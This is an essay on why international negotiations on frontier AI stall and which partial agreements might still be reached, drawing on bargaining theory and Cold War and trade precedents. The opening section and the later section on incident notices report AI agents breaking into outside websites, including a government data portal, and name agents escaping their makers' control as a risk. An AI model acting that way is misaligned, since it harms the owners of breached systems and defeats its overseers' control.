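# Negotiating international frontier AI agreements when talks stall or yield only part of a deal

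## What is being negotiated, and why do the talks stall?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems, and several of the dangers cross borders. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists attacks on infrastructure, help for people who want to make biological weapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online on their own) that escape their makers' control. Agents from the American company OpenAI have already broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Governments have discussed such dangers at international meetings since 2023 and have produced declarations, forums for further talks, a promised emergency line between two capitals and one treaty on human rights. No treaty yet limits how capable a system may be or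 how a company may train it.

A round of talks is a limited series of negotiating sessions under one mandate, the agreed instruction that sets what negotiators may produce and by when. A group whose mandate is to "exchange views", for example, cannot write a treaty. A round is stalled when negotiators make no progress on its central issues, whether the talks are suspended or continue. Delegates to a stalled round may go on meeting and settling minor points for years. A partial agreement covers only some of the issues, parties or obligations originally sought.

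### Where governments are talking

The most direct talks are between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and promised an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI).

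In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it. Neither body can impose legal obligations on states.

The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each ended in a declaration that governments could sign or decline without legal consequence.

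The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty is binding, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no ceiling on frontier systems.

Finally, states are discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Although these talks are not about frontier AI as such, they are the closest current example of governments negotiating treaty language on AI. They have a mandate, a 2026 deadline and a rule that gives every participant a veto.

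The binding treaty does not regulate the race between the leading developers. The talks between the two leading AI powers are more relevant to frontier AI, but their mandate is limited to discussion.

### When a deal exists at all

Whether any of these tracks can end in an agreement depends on each party's no-agreement alternative, which is what it expects if the talks produce nothing. A government that knows its interests will not sign terms worse than that, so a deal is possible only within the range of terms that all parties prefer to their alternatives. If that range is empty, only a change in what the parties expect from failure can help, however skilled the negotiators are.

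An invented example shows how the range can disappear. States A and B are racing to build a decisive AI system. Winning is worth 100 to either state and losing is worth nothing. Racing lowers each side's payoff by 20, which covers both money spent and the risk of an accident. A deal would call off the race and divide the 100, perhaps through shared access to the technology and concessions on trade. If each side gives itself an even chance of winning, racing is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each. A will accept any share of at least 30, and B will let A have up to 70.

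| A's estimate that A wins | B's estimate that B wins | Least A accepts | Most B concedes to A | Range for A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30 | 70 | 30 to 70 |
| 80% | 50% | 60 | 70 | 60 to 70 |
| 95% | 50% | 75 | 70 | none |
| 95% | 5% | 75 | 100 | 75 to 100 |

As A grows surer of victory, its alternative to a deal improves and the range shrinks. In the third row, where A puts its chances at 95%, no deal is possible, because A wants at least 75 and B, which still thinks the race is even, will concede at most 70. With these numbers, the range disappears whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%. In the last row, B agrees that it is losing, and a deal is possible again, on terms that heavily favour A. Disagreement about who is ahead therefore blocks the deal more than the lead itself does. A larger shared cost of racing would widen the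 range in every row.

The example assumes that the parties can divide the prize, which may not be true of AI. If the leaders on one side see a lasting military advantage as something only one of the two states can have, the parties may be unable to split it 60–40, and one would have to compensate the other with something else, such as trade or territory.

### Rivalry over relative position

A deal that benefits a state can still look dangerous if the state worries about how its rival will use its own gains. Political scientists call this the relative-gains problem. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) defines it strictly. The problem exists if, under every possible division of the benefits, at least one state prefers to stay out because it expects the other to grow stronger from the deal and later use that strength against it. This is different from wanting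 a larger share of the benefits, which is far more common. Fearon looked at trade disputes that other scholars had explained by relative gains and found little evidence that any party feared military threats or economic extortion.

Frontier AI is probably closer to the strict case than trade was. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes the goal of the US-China contest as a system that would give its owner a national advantage no rival could match. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned similarly after Trump met China's leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. He called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions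 should involve humans, Bessent says*). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

Commercial motives also shape the same policy, which makes the fear hard to measure. Trump has said he would accept selling China no chips at all, but in a press briefing described in WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), he also pointed to the drawback that China would then make its own.

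### Weak means of checking compliance

A government that cannot tell whether its rival is keeping a promise has little reason to pay for the promise. Fearon writes this down as a condition. Let *r* be the rate at which a state discounts the future, so that a small *r* means it cares a great deal about later years. Let Δ be the time that passes before the other side detects a violation and responds. Cheating on a compliant partner brings *a* per year, and a breakdown of cooperation costs the two states *c*₁ and *c*₂ per year. A deal that gives state 1 a yearly benefit of *z* and state 2 the remaining 1 − *z* will hold only if

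*r*Δ ≤ min { ln[(*a* + *c*₁)/(*a* − *z*)], ln[(*a* + *c*₂)/(*a* − 1 + *z*)] }.

Slow detection raises the left side, and a large reward for cheating lowers the right side. The minimum is set by whichever state has more reason to cheat, so between two equally powerful states an uneven deal is harder to sustain than an even one. This is a problem for the last row of the table above, although a weak state will accept worse terms because it loses more from a breakdown.

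Compliance with a frontier AI agreement would be hard to verify. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that regulators mostly lack the computing power and staff to evaluate a leading model themselves, and so depend on what developers choose to report. A government that struggles to check its own companies will find it even harder to check a rival's. The reward for cheating may also be unusually large. Under Fearon's condition, each side complies because the other would respond to a violation by ceasing to cooperate. He notes in passing that this threat may fail in civil wars, where a single betrayal can cripple the other side for good. A government that believes one secret training run could yield a permanent lead has the same reason to doubt that retaliation would come in time.

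Inspection could close the gap, but inspectors see more than the violations they are looking for. Nikita Khrushchev refused American inspectors in the early 1960s, saying they would spy whatever Washington promised. He told the diplomat Averell Harriman that you cannot stop a mouse from going for the cheese. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute a similar objection to China today, which in their view cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) and training processes. Satellites eventually let each side in the Cold War count the other's missiles, but governments don't yet have a comparable way to monitor what another country's data centres are computing.

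When leaders believe they cannot verify compliance with a deal, Fearon expects them to discuss how verification might become possible, sign vague commitments for political purposes, or not bargain at all. Bessent's stated aim for the November talks is to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. That could fit the first or second of these outcomes, depending on whether the exchange leaves either side better able to judge the other's systems.

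### The consensus rule

Under a consensus rule, a meeting adopts a text only if no participating state objects. The only possible deals are therefore those every state can accept, and the state most content with failure decides how far the text can go. Even a text that almost every state likes can fail. If each of 100 states had a 99% chance of finding a draft acceptable, and they decided independently, the chance that none objected would be about 37%. Real delegations follow allies, trade objections and dislike standing alone, so this calculation overstates the risk of failure.

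Drafters respond by removing whatever provokes an objection. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that UN talks on AI could therefore produce a lowest-common-denominator text, and note that critics said the same of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 text on digital cooperation. They also see value in such texts as a signal that governments are willing to keep talking.

The rule explains a good deal about the CCW and the UN tracks but nothing about the dialogue between Washington and Beijing, where each of the two parties would have a veto under any rule. If the decisive disagreement is between those two, majority voting elsewhere would not resolve it.

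### Approval at home

Negotiators also have to persuade people outside the talks to accept the deal. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at Level I, and constituents at home must approve the result at Level II. A side's win-set is the set of Level I agreements that its constituents would approve, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

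Approval may be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority that the US Senate must give a treaty, but Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that a deal needs before it can take effect. Ministries, unions, armies and public opinion can all ratify or refuse in this sense. The process need not be democratic. The Japanese military, for example, had a special part in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. By the same logic, a frontier AI laboratory is a Level II player if an agreement depends on access to its models or on its engineers' work.

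Because a deal needs approval at home, a leader can sign it in good faith and then lose the vote. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as distinct from voluntary defection, in which a leader breaks a promise because he gains by cheating. The other side suffers just as much in either case. In the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed in a trade round to abolish a customs method known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Fear of such an outcome can stop talks before any vote is held.

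A small win-set can help the side that has it, because it is hard to push a negotiator who can show that his legislature would reject any further concession. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the American side repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that the treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate. The risk is that both sides use this tactic and their win-sets no longer overlap.

American politics on AI and China was unsettled in late 2026. WGCU describes a cabinet divided over chip sales, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour and Bessent more hawkish, though Bessent played down the difference. Midterm elections had just changed Congress. In *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told VOA that Congress could now complicate policy through hearings, investigations and oversight,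 though Trump's own preferences would still carry weight. Understandings that leaders announce without a treaty, like those of the autumn, avoid a Senate vote but give a rival less assurance that the next president will honour them.

Putnam's main case, the Bonn summit of 1978, gives some grounds for hope. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth and the United States to free its oil prices, and all three governments largely kept their promises. In each country, a faction inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but had been losing the argument until the summit. Foreign pressure would have achieved little without these factions. The equivalent question for AI is whether such factions exist in Washington and Beijing. Voters in both American parties turned against the unchecked growth of data centres in the 2026 midterms,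 but the complaints that WGCU reports were about noise and pollution, so these voters may not support a treaty on AI safety.

### Why a long future delays agreement

Political scientists of the 1980s held that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because cheating would bring retaliation later. Fearon agrees that this helps states keep a deal, but argues that it can also make a deal harder to reach. Nearly every agreement could take several forms, and the parties rank them differently. They have to settle on one before they can enforce it, and the longer the terms will bind them, the more reason they have to bargain hard.

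His model has two phases. In the first, two states choose between two deals. One gives state 1 a yearly benefit of *x*, the other gives it a smaller benefit *y*, and state 2 receives whatever is left of 1. Each state holds out for its favourite while paying the yearly cost of having no agreement, until one gives in. In the second phase they live under the chosen deal, subject to the enforcement condition above. If both deals are enforceable and neither state gives way at the start, the expected wait before agreement is

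*T* = (*x* − *y*) / ( *r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)] ).

Because the discount rate *r* is in the denominator, the wait grows without limit as *r* falls towards zero and the future counts for more. Over all the years it will last, the better deal is worth (*x* − *y*)/*r* more than the worse one. That is ten times the yearly difference at a discount rate of 10%, and a hundred times at 1%. A patient state also loses little by conceding next year instead of this year.

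Fearon works through one case, with *x* = 1, *y* = 0 and costs of 5 on each side. At a discount rate (*r*) of 10% a year, the states agree within a year about 63% of the time, even in the slowest equilibrium of the model. With other rates in the same formula, the expected wait rises from one year at 10% to two years at 5% and ten years at 1%. A low *r* means the states are patient, which makes the enforcement condition easier to meet but also delays agreement. If the gains from cooperation will last only a short time, the parties settle sooner, because a favourable clause that soon expires is hardly worth a long standoff.

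The model's most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are available, whereas real negotiators can split the difference. In standard models where both sides know each other's interests and can make any offer, they agree at once, however patient they are. Delay can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, since a side can then hold out to show that it does not need one much. Fearon acknowledges that theory does not settle which case applies, and his historical evidence is only suggestive. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the final concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' legal authority expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the parties let similar deadlines pass while the United States and the European Community waited for each other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon also allows that complexity, scientific disagreement and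 the slow work of building support at home can delay an agreement.

His Cold War case bears most closely on AI. In a 1955 memo, the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching, which in the terms of the example above means the range was empty. Fearon reads the same memo differently: Dulles knew the race was costly, but thought a better deal would come once Moscow tired and chose to wait for it. From outside, an empty range and a decision to hold out look alike. A better offer can end a holdout, but if the range is empty, no offer will work until one side changes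 its view of what happens if the talks fail. Bessent's remark in November 2026 that China is "probably many years behind" in chips would fit either reading.

### Incentives or summit design?

Wilkinson and colleagues think the bargaining range is empty, at least for binding rules. They attribute the failure to incentives and doubt that better-designed summits or clearer principles would change the result. In their account, the United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them through domestic law, so it gains nothing by binding them in a treaty, and it currently prefers to shield them from regulation altogether. China cannot accept the inspections that would make a treaty enforceable. Smaller powers want access to the technology and have lost interest in strict rules. They conclude that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis.

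A November 2026 report from AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of AI's effects on society, reached a similar view. It found that summits, treaties and declarations since 2023 had been piecemeal, that the declarations lacked legal force, and that both leading powers treated AI as a contest they had to win, according to a summary in the Russian daily Коммерсантъ, *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), which drew on the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) puts more weight on clashing values. It proposes starting with a catastrophe that every state wants to avoid and leaving human rights out of the text.

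The American half of the Chatham House argument has a gap. Domestic law lets Washington control American laboratories but not Chinese ones, and a treaty would offer some control over those. American regulation cannot address Bessent's complaint about dangerous Chinese models, so Washington has an incentive to negotiate. That incentive may be outweighed by the belief that staying ahead gives better protection than a promise nobody can check. This belief depends on the state of the race and of verification, both of which can change.

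Wilkinson and colleagues' claim that competition had brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill was too strong, judging by events since March 2026, which are only a partial test. They also wrote that competition was preventing new forums from emerging, but six months later the US and China had created one. In November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", which WGCU calls a new move for a president who had long argued that regulation would help China. Bessent reported an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI.

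The claim about binding rules has held up so far. None of the announced steps requires a company to change a training run or lets an inspector into a data centre. Trump gave no details of the guardrails and did not say when anyone would negotiate them. VOA noted that Bessent's prepared remarks of 10 November did not make clear whether the incident channel was working yet. At the end of the month, Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would operate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of closer cooperation on AI from Shenzhen but no major breakthrough.

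Wilkinson and colleagues had allowed that limited coordination was possible in narrow domains, so steps of this size do not refute their thesis. That exception also makes the thesis easy to defend, since almost any modest agreement can count as narrow. An agreement that let one side examine the other's models, or that bound a named laboratory, would be much harder to reconcile with it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington research institute, expects nothing on that scale. He told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and that Trump was willing to talk at all because he was confident that the United States is ahead. If Chan is right, that confidence makes the talks politically safe in Washington but also makes a binding deal harder to reach.

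## Which parts of a stalled deal can be agreed on their own?

When a comprehensive deal is out of reach, as Chan believes it is for AI, negotiators can settle one issue separately. Trade diplomats call the result an early harvest. Some issues are harder to separate, because governments often accept a concession on one subject in return for a gain on another, and removing one subject can undo that exchange. A separate agreement can also leave the most dangerous activity unregulated. Negotiators met both problems in talks on nuclear tests, strategic missiles and world trade.

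### The test ban of 1963

In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on ending all nuclear tests. Fallout had alarmed people worldwide since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini atoll was almost twice as powerful as expected and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Monitors could detect an explosion in the air or the sea from far away, but underground explosions were harder to identify because they looked like small earthquakes on a seismograph.

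Western and Soviet-bloc experts had met that summer to design a monitoring system. They had signals from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). Their plan called for about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships, which would identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 of these unidentified events a year, and the Americans estimated 100.

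The negotiators then argued for years about how many visits to allow. The figures below come from Time's *Test Ban Chronology* and Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), except for the unconfirmed Western offer of April 1963, which comes from a newspaper report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

| Date | Visits a year sought by the West | Visits a year offered by Moscow |
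|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |
| April 1963 | about 4 (30 over seven years) | 2 to 3 |

By April 1963 the two sides were only one or two inspection visits a year apart, but they based their numbers on different things. The American figure depended on how many tremors the instruments would fail to explain. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he thought inspection unnecessary and was offering two or three visits only for the sake of an agreement. The two sides also hadn't settled how large an area inspectors could search, who would serve on the teams or what would justify a visit. They disagreed about what each had already offered, too. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, after which Soviet officials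 believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed two to four visits. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

A ban that left out underground tests needed no inspectors. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961 and one that also covered outer space and the oceans in August 1962. Moscow refused both, but changed its position in July 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Moscow and Washington and while protests against fallout continued. On 15 July Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would not accept even one inspection but was ready to sign a ban covering the three environments, as Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The negotiators finished the text in ten days, largely because they worked from the draft Moscow had rejected the year before.

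The negotiators also set other subjects aside. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, stopped insisting that a non-aggression pact accompany the treaty, and Harriman stopped pressing for talks on the spread of nuclear weapons. The Americans gave up an exception for peaceful explosions in return for a right to withdraw.

The resulting Limited Test Ban Treaty banned only tests that could be detected. Kennedy (1963), in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, assured senators that it prohibited only tests "that we ourselves can police" and that underground testing would continue. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, explain that he had won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, by promising aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories.

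That promise may have broken an informal understanding. An August 1963 memo, published by the U.S. State Department as *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, describes a proposal by the American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson that the United States restrain its underground testing unless the Soviets tested excessively. The memo cites conflicting records of whether Thompson had already told the Soviets this. If he had, according to the memo, they must have seen the bargain with the Joint Chiefs as a low blow.

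After the 1963 treaty, testing moved underground and, in the United States, became more frequent than in the 1950s. The yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 683 American tests after 1963, two-thirds of the country's total, and 494 Soviet ones. The United States averaged about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and 45 a year from 1964 to 1970, still well below the 96 tests of 1962. Fallout dropped sharply, which was the treaty's main purpose, but it did not disappear. France and China stayed outside the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that some underground explosions also leaked radioactive gas across borders.

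The technical reason for leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty soon disappeared. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor these tests as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963. But governments did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it is still not in force. Kimball and Boese think the 1963 treaty contributed to the delay, because it removed the most visible harm and with it much of the public pressure for a full ban. The treaty's preamble committed the parties to keep seeking an end to all tests, but when other members tried in 1991 to extend the treaty to underground tests, the United States made clear that it would block the amendment.

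### Missile defences and the warhead gap

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969 and soon deadlocked over what to limit first. The Soviets wanted to settle anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, before offensive weapons. The Americans worried about giving up their ABM programme, which the Soviets wanted to stop, while Soviet missile numbers were still rising. Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

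The United States and the Soviet Union announced a compromise on 20 May 1971. They would concentrate on an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) treaty that year and, together with it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons (Nixon 1971, *Remarks Announcing an Agreement on Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*). Under this wording, Moscow could put missile defence first but could not get the ABM treaty without also accepting some limits on offensive weapons. The wording also postponed the argument over which offensive weapons to include.

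The leaders signed both agreements in May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each side 200 defensive interceptors, later reduced to 100. The Interim Agreement stopped construction of new intercontinental missile silos and capped submarine-launched missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Soviet ceilings were higher, partly because Soviet construction was already under way and partly to offset American advantages in bombers and overseas bases. Several senators objected, and the Senate demanded roughly equal limits in any later agreement.

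The ABM Treaty had no end date, while the freeze on offensive missiles lasted five years, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). The United States had therefore traded a lasting limit on its defences for a temporary limit on Soviet missiles. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), attributed to Kissinger's office, predicted complaints that the United States had accepted useless defences and done nothing to reduce the offensive threat. The Soviets also saw themselves as giving something up, since the freeze halted construction that was going well.

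The larger gap was that the freeze limited launchers but not warheads. Engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, using multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). A side could therefore replace a single-warhead missile with one carrying three and still comply. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970 and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s, so both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while both sides complied with the freeze.

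The omission was partly due to the difficulty of verification. Satellite photographs can't show how many warheads are inside a missile. A US government paper in the National Security Archive concluded that counting them would require random inspections of deployed missiles, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse. It proposed a ban on flight tests instead. Each side could watch the other's test flights from a distance, and no military would rely on a warhead system that had never flown. According to the paper, Soviet testing had not yet gone too far for this to work, although the Defense Department disagreed.

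Washington never offered the Soviets a ban on both testing and producing MIRVs. A former member of the American delegation told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he had asked for permission to add a production ban to the American proposal, and Washington refused. Without it the offer had little appeal for Moscow, because the United States had already tested the weapon and could have gone on making it. Senior Soviet officials later told him that their government would have accepted a test ban. He did not doubt that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, sincerely believed it would not. Kieninger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, blames Nixon and Kissinger for what he calls the "MIRV mistake". The recollections of one side's negotiators cannot prove that Moscow would have signed, but they weaken the excuse that a MIRV ban was impossible to check.

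### Doha and the customs deal

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) launched the Doha Round in 2001 as a "single undertaking", meaning one package of about 20 subjects (WTO, *The Doha Round texts and related documents*, 2014). Negotiators summarise the rule as "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". A country that wanted new markets for its factories could offer cuts in farm subsidies, and neither side had to commit before it knew what it would receive. Members also promised to put the needs of developing countries at the centre of the work (CUTS International, *From Doha to Nur Sultan*, 2023). Many of those countries expected that linking the subjects would hold richer members to that promise.

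The declaration that opened the round made an exception to the rule, allowing members to put early agreements into effect before the rest was ready, provided that they counted them in the final balance (WTO, 2001). For years members made little use of it, since an item that was easy for one country was often traded for a hard item elsewhere. Formally separating a topic did not guarantee progress either. Talks on the rules for settling trade disputes were outside the package, yet members still missed their deadline of May 2003.

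In July 2008 ministers met in Geneva to settle the main terms. Pascal Lamy, then head of the WTO, reported that positions had converged on 18 of the 20 topics on their list. The meeting collapsed over the 19th, a safeguard that would let developing countries raise farm tariffs when imports surged. India wanted the safeguard to be available after a fairly small surge, and the United States wanted to require a larger one. Under the single undertaking, the progress on the 18 topics produced no agreement.

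Trade ministers conceded in 2011 that the WTO's Doha round was at an impasse and that members could look for smaller agreements. At Bali in December 2013, they agreed on rules for quicker and simpler customs procedures, known as trade facilitation, along with a few decisions on farming and the poorest countries. Customs reform was unusually easy to agree on separately because much of the benefit goes to the country that reforms, whose importers get their goods sooner even if its neighbours don't reform. Developing countries could also set their own timetables for many of the duties and ask for help with the costs.

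Even so, countries that had hoped to exchange this concession for farm reform lost bargaining power by making it. In July 2014 India blocked the legal step needed to bring the customs agreement into the WTO's rules, because it wanted firmer protection for its public food stocks. It let the agreement through that November after reaching an understanding with the United States. The agreement took effect in 2017.

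The rest of the round stayed stalled. In December 2015 the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still defending the original bargain in *The Doha Mandate and the Value of the Doha Work Programme*, and that month ministers acknowledged that they no longer agreed on whether to reaffirm it. The Bali deal may have removed some of the pressure to finish the package, but it probably did little more harm than that, because the package had already been stuck for five years. Members later reached an agreement on fisheries subsidies in the same way.

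### Testing whether an issue will separate

Verification is the first thing to consider, because packages often stall when one side demands access that another refuses. A part of the deal is easier to detach if each side can check compliance from outside the other's borders, as with nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. A part can also work with weak checks if cheating brings little reward, as with the customs agreement, where a country that ignores the rules mostly inconveniences its own traders.

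Negotiators also need to ask what a partial agreement is worth if nothing follows it, even when its preamble anticipates a further agreement. After the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, it took 33 years to complete a comprehensive one. The 1963 treaty did little to slow weapons development, but cleaner air was enough to justify it.

The effect on bargaining power can be written as a rough condition. Suppose that the part is worth *v* to a state and that the competition it diverts elsewhere does harm *d*. Let *R* be the value of the remaining package, *p*₀ the chance of getting that package while the part stays inside, and *p*₁ the chance once the part has gone. Releasing the part pays if

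*v* − *d* > (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*R*.

If the remaining package is worth 100 and releasing the part would lower its chances from 20% to 10%, the state loses 10 in expected value. It should release the part only if *v* − *d* is above 10. If the package had only a 4% chance before the release, the loss cannot exceed 4. A long stall lowers the package's chances, so a state loses less by releasing a part, which helps explain why Bali was possible in 2013 and not in 2003. These values differ between states. India had more to lose on food stocks than most members did, and it acted accordingly. A successful small deal may also build trust and make *p*₁ higher than *p*₀, in which case releasing the part does not reduce the package's expected value.

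The harm *d* depends on how well the unregulated activity can replace the regulated one. Weapons designers could learn most of what they needed from underground tests, and a missile with three warheads was more useful to a military planner than one with a single warhead. In both cases the limit covered something the competitors could do without. Customs reform had no such substitute, because a government gains nothing by moving its paperwork elsewhere.

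### Four AI measures

The table shows how the answers to these questions differ across four measures that governments could agree on separately from a wider frontier AI deal. The answers are judgements, and better monitoring would change several of them.

| Measure | Can a rival check it? | Value if nothing follows | Bargaining power given up | Where competition could move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
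| Notices of serious incidents | Partly | Clear | Little | Almost nowhere |
| Exchange of evaluation methods | Partly | Clear | Little, for most methods | Training models to pass known tests |
| Reports of large training runs | Poorly without inspection | Modest | Some | Runs just below the reporting line |
| A limit on training | Not reliably at present | High if both comply, negative if one cheats | A great deal | Better algorithms and heavier use of computing after training |

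Incident notices are the easiest part of a stalled deal to agree separately. A government can't be sure that its rival reports everything, but an incident that crosses a border may come to light anyway, as OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian data portal did. Each warning is also useful to the government that receives it, even if its rival withholds others. The promised US-China incident channel is one example. If the channel keeps accidents small and quiet, voters may lose interest in stronger rules, as experience with the 1963 ban on open-air nuclear tests suggests. That would be a poor reason to refuse warnings, just as it would have been a poor reason to continue the tests.

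Developers and governments use evaluation methods to find out what a model can do, including whether it can help with a cyberattack. Each side could run the tests it received on its own models and judge whether they were any good, but it wouldn't know whether the other side had kept back better ones. An attacker could also learn what to try from some test materials, so governments would probably share general procedures more readily than the most sensitive test questions.

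In the longer term, such an exchange could help with verification. At the Moscow meeting of July 1963, the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, proposed that scientists from the three countries study together how to tell explosions from earthquakes. Khrushchev saw no point, because the proposed treaty did not cover underground tests. Seismologists solved much of the problem within a few years, but by then the political opportunity had passed. If governments sign an AI agreement without limits on training, joint research on how to check such limits would be worth starting at once.

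Reports of large training runs would need a compute threshold, the number of calculations above which a run must be reported. Since outsiders can't yet tell what a data centre is computing, a rival would have to trust the developer's figures or send inspectors, whom China is unlikely to admit. Developers could also stay under the threshold by splitting up the work or by improving a smaller model after its main training, much as MIRVs added warheads without adding launchers. The reports would also show each government how far ahead or behind it was, which neither may want to disclose without getting something in return. This measure looks better suited to the method of May 1971, in which each side made its concession only together with the other's. For example, Beijing might report its runs in return for easier access to American chips, although Washington has lately been moving in the opposite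 direction.

A limit on training would not work as a separate measure for now, because each side would give up much of its bargaining power and could not check that the other was complying. The MIRV case suggests where to look for a way to check compliance. The American officials who proposed a flight-test ban looked for a step that every developer of the weapon had to take in the open, rather than trying to count hidden warheads. A company that wants customers has to release its AI models publicly, but a government that wants a military advantage could train a system and use it without releasing it.

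## Can states sign a framework first and settle the duties later?

Negotiators who can't finish a package can detach one part of it, or they can sign a treaty on the whole subject and leave the hardest duties for later. The first treaty is called a framework convention, and a later treaty that adds specific duties is called a protocol. Governments have used this method for the ozone layer, climate change, biodiversity and tobacco. Within three years of signing the first ozone treaty, they agreed to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Climate negotiators are still arguing over who should cut emissions and by how much, more than thirty years after their first treaty.

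### What the first text fixes and what it leaves open

Most framework conventions share a few standard elements, according to *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of whether AI needs such a treaty by Villalobos and Maas, two researchers affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI. The convention sets an objective that will also guide later protocols. It commits members in general terms to act, for example by taking "measures" or developing policies. These commitments are legally binding but so vague that a government can hardly break them. The convention also creates a secretariat and a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all member states that can negotiate protocols.

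Some frameworks leave less to settle later. In the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, governments wrote detailed rules for shipping waste across borders and left to a protocol only the question of who pays for damage. Villalobos and Maas call this a hybrid.

The rules for adding duties later vary. Under the Pandemic Agreement, for example, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2025 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), any party may propose a protocol. The conference of the parties must try to adopt it by consensus but may, as a last resort, adopt it by a three-quarters majority vote. The protocol binds only the parties that join it, so a state that loses the vote takes on no new duty.

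An annex, by contrast, is part of the treaty itself. The conference may decide that a technical annex binds every party that does not object in writing within six months. This procedure suits lists and definitions that need frequent updating, but it would be harder to use for anything a government regards as a concession.

A framework is easier to conclude than a full treaty because it has few of the long-lasting terms that, in Fearon's account, states hold out longest over. The same states must still bargain over those terms when they negotiate the protocol that sets their duties, so signing a framework first helps only if something makes that later negotiation easier.

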